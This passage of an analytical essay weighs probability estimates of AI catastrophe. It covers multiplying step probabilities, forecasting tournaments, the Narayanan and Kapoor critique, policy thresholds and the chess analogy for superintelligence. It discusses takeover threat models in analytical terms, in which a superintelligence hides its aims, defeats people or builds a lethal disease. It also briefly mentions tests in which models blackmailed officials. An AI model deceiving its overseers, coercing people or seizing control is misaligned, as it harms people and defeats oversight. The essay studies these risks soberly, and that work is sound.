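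**People catch it and ban it (60 per cent).** Harms says this takes five steps. The AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, join forces against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites the reviewer's own arithmetic, which gives five steps at 80 per cent each a one in three chance of all happening. The review cites Chernobyl as a precedent for shutting down a technology after a disaster, but many countries kept their nuclear power stations and some are building more. Harms thinks governments would more likely respond to an AI disaster by taking over the research and racing one another.

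**The AI can't win (20 per cent).** Bentham's Bulldog argues that intelligence alone may not be enough to take over the world, and Harms sees a real insight in that. But by the fifth stage a superintelligence exists and nobody has stopped it, and Harms sees no reason to suppose that it lacks the laboratories, money or human helpers it might need to run experiments.

Harms is most convincing on the third stage. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the chance that other methods would work should fall. He is less fair on the fourth stage, where he splits survival into five requirements and so makes it look unlikely in just the way he complains about. But he is using the reviewer's own reasoning against the reviewer, and doesn't offer one in three as his own estimate.

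Suppose we accept both criticisms anyway, so that better methods have a 40 per cent chance of working instead of 70, and the fourth stage has a one in three chance of preventing catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.8, or 8.7 per cent. If we also drop the first and fourth stages, because pessimists themselves want a ban, the chance is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14 per cent. If ordinary training were also sure to fail, it would be 48 per cent. The reply therefore gives good reasons to think 2.6 per cent is too low, but catastrophe is nearly certain only if one is also nearly sure that better alignment methods will fail and that the AI will win.

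Harms doesn't claim to have shown this. He thinks anyone who gives doom less than a 5 per cent chance if superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed. But he thinks a reader without expert knowledge who comes away from the 2025 book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made an error, because no single book on such a controversial subject should make anyone so sure. He says their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

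### Which outcome needs everything to happen?

Soares thinks critics have the conjunction backwards, because survival requires many things to go right and failure at any one of them could be fatal. In his view, there must be some way of using early superintelligence that leaves the world safe, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. Researchers must also solve alignment well enough and soon enough, and the organisation in charge must be competent and well-meaning enough to use the result properly.

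Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also ask what would save humanity, and find four possibilities. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, says this approach reverses the usual debate because it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for what could prevent it.

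The reversal puts more pressure on optimists to explain themselves, but it doesn't mean that survival requires several things to go right together. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so destruction still requires all four to fail, as it does in Bentham's Bulldog's list. If each story has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose that Soares's picture comes down to four requirements for survival, each with an even chance of being met once the earlier ones are met. The chance of survival is then about 6 per cent, and the chance of destruction about 94 per cent. The same even chances give opposite results because the first calculation requires four steps for destruction and the second requires four for survival.

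The two conclusions can't both be right, and comparing how the two lists fit together can show which is wrong. Most of Soares's requirements are about making alignment work, which is only one of the survival stories. If alignment failed, the others, such as a ban, would remain. On the other hand, treating alignment as a single story with an even chance makes it easy to forget how much has to happen for it to work. Anyone making such an estimate should work out the chances of survival and catastrophe separately. If the two don't add up to 100 per cent, some of the numbers were chosen to sound suitably uncertain.

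The survival side is worth pursuing only up to a point. The forecaster Eli Lifland suggested paying more attention to what a good outcome would need. In an exchange printed in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith replied that asking for the chance of a nearly ideal future was too broad, because that future could also fail to arrive if people misused aligned AI, if dangers unrelated to AI intervened, or if things turned out merely mediocre. He agreed that it matters how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody uses AI systems that would disempower humanity.

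Leaving out routes to disaster can still make an estimate too low. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" route, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen without any system trying to seize power, so Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only misaligned power-seeking, doesn't include it. Harms mentions a similar gradual loss of control, as well as misuse and dangers that nobody has thought of.

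These routes count towards p(doom), but they give much less support to the claim that a superintelligence would have hostile aims and win. Harms argues that misuse still fits the book's title, since everyone would be dead. He admits in a footnote that this comes close to replacing the disputed claim with one that is easier to defend.

Listing many routes to catastrophe can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this error to the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone names ten ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 10 per cent chance. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. But if they are ten descriptions of one event, such as a misaligned system taking over by hacking, by bribery or with robots, the chance may be no more than 10 per cent. Someone who is reluctant to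 assign small probabilities can make almost any outcome look likely by listing more ways it could happen.

Cappelen and colleagues show how much the chance of destruction depends on the inputs by calculating it for several imaginary people, who differ in how much they trust each story. A strong optimist who gives every story a 90 per cent chance gets one in ten thousand. A pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, giving the four stories chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent in order, gets 21.6 per cent, and someone who puts most hope in a ban gets 48 per cent.

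Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. However, their estimate covers the next few thousand years, and even tiny risks add up over so long a period. A one in a thousand chance of disaster each year gives a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years. They pointed to this time frame in their reply to Rory Svarc, who had defended the alignment story against them. The long time frame makes their estimate hard to compare with one like Hubinger's, which covers the next ten years.

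### Two equally credible views

People often cannot decide between two overall views of how AI will go. Suppose a reader finds two such views equally credible. On the pessimistic view, each of five steps to catastrophe has a 98 per cent chance, given the ones before it, while on the optimistic view each has a 40 per cent chance.

On the pessimistic view, each of the five steps has a 98 per cent chance of being true, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. On the optimistic view, each step has a 40 per cent chance, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. The average of these two results is about 46 per cent. But averaging the two views at each step first gives 69 per cent per step, and the chance of catastrophe is then 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent.

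The lower number is a mistake. The first step is much more likely to happen if the pessimists are right, so if it happens, the reader should trust them more. The table shows how the chance of each later step should rise as earlier ones occur.

| Step | Credence in the pessimistic view before the step | Chance of the step | Chance of every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 56% |
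| 3 | 86% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 46% |

Multiplying these conditional chances gives 46 per cent, the same as averaging the final answers. A reader who puts 69 per cent on each of the five steps is ignoring what they would have learned from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's complaint about Silver is that he makes this mistake. For the same reason, a 70 per cent chance of success for better alignment methods looks too high once ordinary training has failed.

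If the uncertainty about each step is separate, though, 16 per cent is correct. This would be the case if the reader were quite sure that each step had a 69 per cent chance whatever happened before, as with five rolls of a loaded die. Passing the first step would then give no information about the second. The steps to an AI catastrophe are probably somewhere in between. The difficulty of alignment affects several of them at once, but knowing it would help little in predicting whether governments would agree to a ban.

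The reader has to decide how much to trust each view before averaging them, and no method of averaging can settle that. If the reader puts 10 per cent trust in the pessimists, instead of the 50 per cent in the example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 46 to about 10 per cent. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right, so the reader has to judge their reasons and can't substitute five more numbers for that judgement. Both views could also be wrong, or could leave out the same route to disaster.

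### When to trust the product

Splitting a claim into steps is most useful against someone who finds each step plausible but feels certain of the whole. Suppose someone has built superintelligence, and four things must still go wrong before it causes a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent sure of the catastrophe, a person must be almost 99 per cent sure of each one on average, so showing that each is likely isn't enough. Pessimists can justify that much confidence if they have strong evidence for a single cause that would defeat every safeguard, such as an AI that is far cleverer than people and hides its aims from the start.

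Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is falsely reassuring when it turns uncertainty about each step into confidence about the total. Someone who assigns 50 per cent to each of five steps because they have no idea ends up 97 per cent sure that there will be no catastrophe. I would rely on the product only for steps that have their own evidence. A step deserves its own factor if a person can say what would change their mind about it without changing their mind about the others.

 

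By the same arithmetic, people need a lot of confidence to dismiss the danger. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. To keep the total risk under 5 per cent, that person must be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful. To keep it under 1 per cent, they would have to be 95 per cent sure.

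## How much weight can probability estimates of catastrophe bear?

Anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe needs grounds for the figure, whether they state it directly or multiply the probabilities of each step. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has adequate grounds, and in October 2026 they judged the newer figures no more rigorous. They accept forecasting in general, and even forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they don't want governments to act on extinction forecasts. A state that restricts what people do owes them a justification, and in their view that justification shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

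### Three ways to justify a number

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer uses the records of similar drivers to estimate how likely a driver is to crash. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Extinction by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few for a good trend, and that any trend would describe current AI, not the future AI people are worried about.

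A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur. Scientists can also calculate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters have estimated how much computation the human brain does to guess how much an equally capable AI would need. Even a correct estimate would give no evidence about whether people would keep control of that AI.

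That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still ask people to trust it because of a good track record. But skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, so few people would believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gets the basics of Bayesian reasoning wrong, since Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. This partly misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can have a degree of belief about a unique event. They ask why a government should act on another person's degree of belief.

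Their argument works well against any precise figure. It is less convincing if it means that no evidence bears on the question, because an estimate can be better than a guess without being based on past frequencies. Experiments on unintended goals, tests in which models blackmail officials, and companies' reactions to the incidents of 2026 are all relevant. They can't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 or 15 per cent, but they make both 0.001 per cent and 99.9 per cent hard to defend.

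Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These selection effects are plausible. They add that the usual scoring rules penalise forecasters heavily when something they called impossible happens, so someone who is unsure has a reason to report the top of the range. This argument is less persuasive because, as they note in a footnote, the best strategy is to report the average. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent should say about 5 per cent, which is also the right figure for deciding what precautions are worth taking.

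### What groups of forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, including 32 AI experts, and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

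Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.1 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for AI experts. The AI experts' estimates of extinction varied widely, with a quarter at 12 per cent or more and a quarter at 0.25 per cent or less.

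The experts were hardly a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which worry about AI is common.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would be around to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants would be. Some participants have explained the result by saying that they were tired by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated.

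A second study removed some of these problems. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

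The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, so the concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. Many participants attributed the changes in their numbers to something other than the arguments. Yet each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

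Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which species died out after a cleverer one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

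The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. A sceptic's tiny figure for 2100 therefore doesn't mean the sceptic thinks AI is safe.

The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not have counted, though many pessimists fear that outcome.

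The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within a five-year period. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

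Superforecasters sometimes rate the risk from AI higher than experts do. The panel also estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, the median expert 62 and the median member of the public 35. Superforecasters seem to expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that it will kill everyone.

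### What the figures of 2026 refer to

Unlike Hubinger's, some warnings in September 2026 included no number. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, as saying that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die.

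The figures that commentators compare often describe different events:

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Extinction or near-permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | Extinction or near-permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 |
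| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | About 2036 |
| Hinton, as Axios reports | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

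The panel's experts and Hubinger both gave 10 per cent, but for very different outcomes and periods. The experts were estimating the chance that an event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is much easier to imagine than one that kills everybody, as in Hubinger's estimate. His figure is more than 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, and it covers a period about an eighth as long.

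The same person can give two different estimates. In 2024, Hinton put the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent after taking other people's opinions into account, but his own impression was more than 50 per cent. Averaging his adjusted figure with his colleagues' figures partly counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

The same number can also mean different things to different people. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10 per cent may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million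 times lower. Experts are probably less easily swayed by wording, but the gap is a reason not to treat the public's percentages as settled beliefs.

Marcus's more specific objection to the insiders, according to Talking Points Memo, is that most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect the fatal event to come. This is a good reason to separate what Hubinger knows from what he is guessing. When he says that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence, he is talking about his own job, but whether a hostile AI could make a disease that killed everyone is a question for biologists. Biologists, in turn, don't know what future AI systems will be able to do, so nobody is an expert on the whole question.

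### Does the forecasters' record show who is right?

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the gloomier experts. She also told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that wishes affect them. Her main point is that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". If we are clueless, though, it is hard to see how she can tell which group is closer. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who trusts these figures at all should prefer the superforecasters, because generalists trained in forecasting have often beaten specialists.

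The tournament's first results give this preference little support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Language models scored far higher than the superforecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. On average, superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

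They did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction in the same way, because extinction also requires that powerful AI has dangerous goals, that people fail to control it and that it can kill everyone. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their 0.12 per cent estimate for extinction would have risen only to 0.13 per cent.

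Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and the experts on the 2026 panel thought rapid progress made catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by five gives 1.9 per cent, which is much more worrying but still far below Hubinger's figure. The superforecasters' errors on AI are therefore a reason to trust their low estimate less, but those errors don't show what should replace it.

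Forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. By 2024, green hydrogen cost more, and far less carbon dioxide was being captured from the air, than either group had expected. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule can help estimate the risk of extinction, because the first always predicts survival and the second has no trend to extend.

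The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that already have answers and their beliefs about existential risk. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, but even someone who forecasts the AI of 2030 perfectly could be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI in 2060.

### Three hundred comparable events

Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1 per cent chance on each occasion and another gives it 0.1 per cent. Over 300 comparable and independent occasions, the first expects three disasters and the second expects 0.3. The table shows the probability of each result under each forecast.

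| Disasters in 300 occasions | If the true chance is 1% | If the true chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 74% |
| One | 15% | 22% |
| Two | 22% | 3% |
| Three or more | 58% | 0.4% |

Seeing no disasters would be strong evidence for the second forecaster, seeing three would be decisive evidence for the first, and seeing one would favour neither by much. For a rare illness or the failure of a machine part, researchers can collect 300 cases. For extinction by AI, they would need about 300 civilisations that had each built superintelligence, and they have none. A smaller disaster might teach people something about the danger, but it would not count as one of these cases.

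Narayanan and Kapoor do a harder version of this calculation, comparing two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The second, however, never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95 per cent likely to have the better score.

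That number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, so luck obscures the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both equally wherever they agreed, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If every event had a true chance below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. An exaggerated estimate of a rare risk can therefore be detected in principle, contrary to what the essay suggests. It cannot be detected here because of the lack of comparable events, which would make an underestimate just as hard to detect.

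### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can give them a good estimate of the risk, and their decisions can imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose delaying AI development by a year would do 1 unit of harm and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do 200 units. If the chance of catastrophe without the delay is *p*, the delay prevents an expected 0.1 × 200 × *p* units of harm, which is more than 1 only if *p* is above 5 per cent. A government that weighs only these harms and rejects the delay is acting as if *p* were below 5 per cent.

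Vague words don't avoid this problem. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman notes that Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", and asks which range. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has some stake in how much weight such estimates are given.

Hickman also thinks numbers help people see how they would change their minds. In her example, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one in a thousand risk is one in a hundred thousand, ten times the person's total estimate. The mistake still gives her view some support, because nobody could have found it if the person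 had called the risk "negligible".

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that refusing to restrict AI needn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe. The refusal may follow from the principle that governments must justify limits on freedom in terms most people could accept. That principle is reasonable, but it only establishes who has to produce the evidence. It doesn't help a government predict what will happen if it waits for evidence that cannot arrive in time.

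The best part of their case is that the argument for some policies, such as the resilience measures they favour, hardly depends on the probability estimate. The table below uses illustrative figures to compare each of three imaginary policies with doing nothing, assuming a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units.

| Policy | Cost | Other benefits | Share of risk removed | Worth it if *p* is above |
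|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cyber defence and incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 1% | 0% |
| One-year delay | 1 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Long halt | 20 | 0 | 90% | 11% |

Cyber defence is worthwhile even if *p* is zero, because it prevents ordinary crime. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent should support only this measure. At 10 per cent the delay is also worthwhile, and at 15 per cent so is the halt. A person can therefore support a halt in this example without being nearly certain of catastrophe, but someone whose estimate ranges from 1 to 20 per cent will not know whether to support one.

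Englander, who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, agrees that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but suggests that they should also help if the risk is high. In the table, cyber defence meets the first condition but leaves 99 per cent of the risk in place. Englander also points out that if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the pair can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk.

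A government with a threshold for action may need only a rough estimate of the risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that under many risk management frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally require action. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 per cent and spread evenly over the decade, it would come to about 5 per cent over five years. That is below the threshold, though the frameworks were presumably designed for catastrophes milder than human extinction.

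Narayanan and Kapoor compare the use of small probabilities of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. The comparison is fair when an argument relies on a one in a billion chance and trillions of possible future people, but much less fair at 1 per cent, which means 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive now.

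Véliz thinks that panic over these forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may become paralysed or give undeserved power to people who promise safety. This could well happen, but it is also a prediction, and she cites no past panics to support it. A proposal to put one company in charge of AI for everyone's protection would deserve her suspicion more than a rule requiring all companies to report incidents.

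Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that an overall p(doom) is the wrong number for choosing a policy. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that governments would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. A low p(doom) may likewise depend on the forecaster expecting governments to act. Half of the experts on the 2026 panel gave at least even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. To judge a policy, a government needs estimates of the chance of catastrophe with and without it, but surveys of extinction risk rarely collect either.

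## Can the end be predicted without the path, and could evidence refute the prediction?

Pessimists have no past cases to count, so they defend their confidence by arguing that they don't need to know how events will unfold, because some endpoints are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Radioactive decay is one such case. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay. But the chance that it lasts an hour is one half multiplied by itself 60 times, or about one in a billion billion.

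Yudkowsky and Soares's usual example of predicting the end without the path is the chess program Stockfish. They say in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that only someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish could predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win.

Chess players can put a number on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

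expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's rating advantage. If D is 400, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If D is 800, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games. The formula uses only the two ratings, so a person who can't predict a single move can still apply it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves that produce it. They explain that the rules of chess have far more consequences than anyone can work out, and that a stronger player knows more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks bad to a weaker player, that player should conclude that they have missed something. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds outside chess, so that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes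 easier to predict that it will get whatever it was aiming for.

### Where the chess comparison breaks down

Elo forecasts in chess are reliable because they draw on a huge number of recorded games. AlphaZero, for example, lost only 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Humanity and superintelligence have no ratings because they have never competed. Chess also has fixed rules, whereas an AI in a real conflict would have to experiment to find out what worked.

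The two sides in chess also start with equal forces. The same post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and a grandmaster's at about 2,500, and values a pawn at about 200 points. It concludes that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen and would reliably lose. By the Elo formula, removing the queen would raise the grandmaster's expected score from 0.003 to 0.997. This calculation is too simple, since chess programs trained to play without a queen have beaten some grandmasters in fast games. But a big enough material advantage beats skill, and people would start with the armies, factories and power stations. Nobody knows how many points those are worth against a superintelligence, or how many of these assets people will have handed over to AI by the time one exists.

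Barnett raised further doubts in 2024, a year before he and his Mechanize co-founders published their essay. He asked why the contest should pit all humans against all AIs, and why one side's gain should be the other's loss. In chess one player's gain is the other's loss, but a rich country can gain more from trade than its neighbour while both end up better off. He also asked what winning means, since an AI could end up with more resources than people without killing them.

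The biggest gap in the comparison is that Stockfish's goal is known, because its programmers designed it to win, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict. The chess example therefore supports only the claim that a superintelligence would achieve its goals. To predict extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that achieving nearly any goal it might have would be fatal to people.

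Yudkowsky argues that such a claim can be less bold than it sounds. His LessWrong post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* describes a man who planned to play a new national lottery and put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't." The prediction that he will lose may startle him, but it takes no special knowledge to make. Yudkowsky calls this an antiprediction. The pessimists' claim about goals is similar, because they think goals that leave people alive are as rare as winning tickets.

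We can be confident that someone who buys a lottery ticket will lose because the lottery company draws the numbers at random. If the buyer could influence the draw, they might have a good chance of winning. AI developers can influence which goals a system learns, and nobody knows how rare safe goals are among those that training tends to produce.

Pessimists also argue that many different paths lead to the same end. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any one path becomes very unlikely as details are added. After ten forks with even odds, each path has a chance of about one in a thousand. If all the paths end in catastrophe, catastrophe is certain however unlikely each path is. But if each fork also has a 10 per cent chance of leading to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

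Stockfish wins at chess by many different paths because it adjusts to whatever its opponent does. A hostile superintelligence could do the same. But none exists yet, and companies and governments, many of them trying to avoid catastrophe, will choose what to build. So the endpoint argument gives fairly strong support to the prediction that a hostile superintelligence would win a fight with people, but much weaker support to the prediction that one will exist.

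### Could anything refute the theory?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett complained in 2024 that people at MIRI rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so their theory appears unfalsifiable. He argued that anyone with a model of the world good enough to support such sweeping, confident claims should be able to use it to make new predictions about earlier AI systems, which would let others check the model.

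Barnett objected to the pessimists' confidence. He agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent. He also didn't consider all pessimists' views unfalsifiable, and made an exception for a forecaster who thought a disaster on this scale more likely than not but had published detailed predictions about the next several years.

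He thought the appeal to endpoints was a way of avoiding the question. Good endpoint predictions do usually come with others that people can check sooner. Climate scientists can't say whether it will rain on a given day in 2100, but their models for 2100 also give temperatures for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear next month. Even the prediction about the radioactive atom depends on measurements of many other atoms of the same kind.

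Some pessimists answer that they expect disaster because nobody understands how advanced AI will work, so it isn't strange that they can't predict much about it. This lack of understanding is a good reason for caution, but not for being 95 per cent sure of any outcome.

Critics also say Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would develop. They say he expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself, gave neural networks little chance and underrated the importance of computing power. His defenders can reply that people sometimes predict the outcome correctly but get the path wrong. Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds could, but he designed wings like a bird's, and the planes that eventually worked did not flap. However, his correct prediction that flight was possible is more like the pessimists' claim that people can build superintelligence than their claim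 that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's mistakes don't refute his forecast of catastrophe, but they make it harder to accept on trust.

Barnett and colleagues made the charge more fully in 2025. They consider a theory of how AI learns unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts nothing about any system before superintelligence, though they agree that demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict language models or that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along.

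Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to theology. They say the two reason at length about ideal, all-powerful beings that nobody has observed, explain their concepts through parables, and end with a choice between alignment and extinction. By Barnett and colleagues' definition, belief in a flat Earth would not be theological, because it comes from observation, however badly interpreted. The comparison is more insulting than useful, since physicists also reason about things nobody has observed. A fairer criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than their tests justify.

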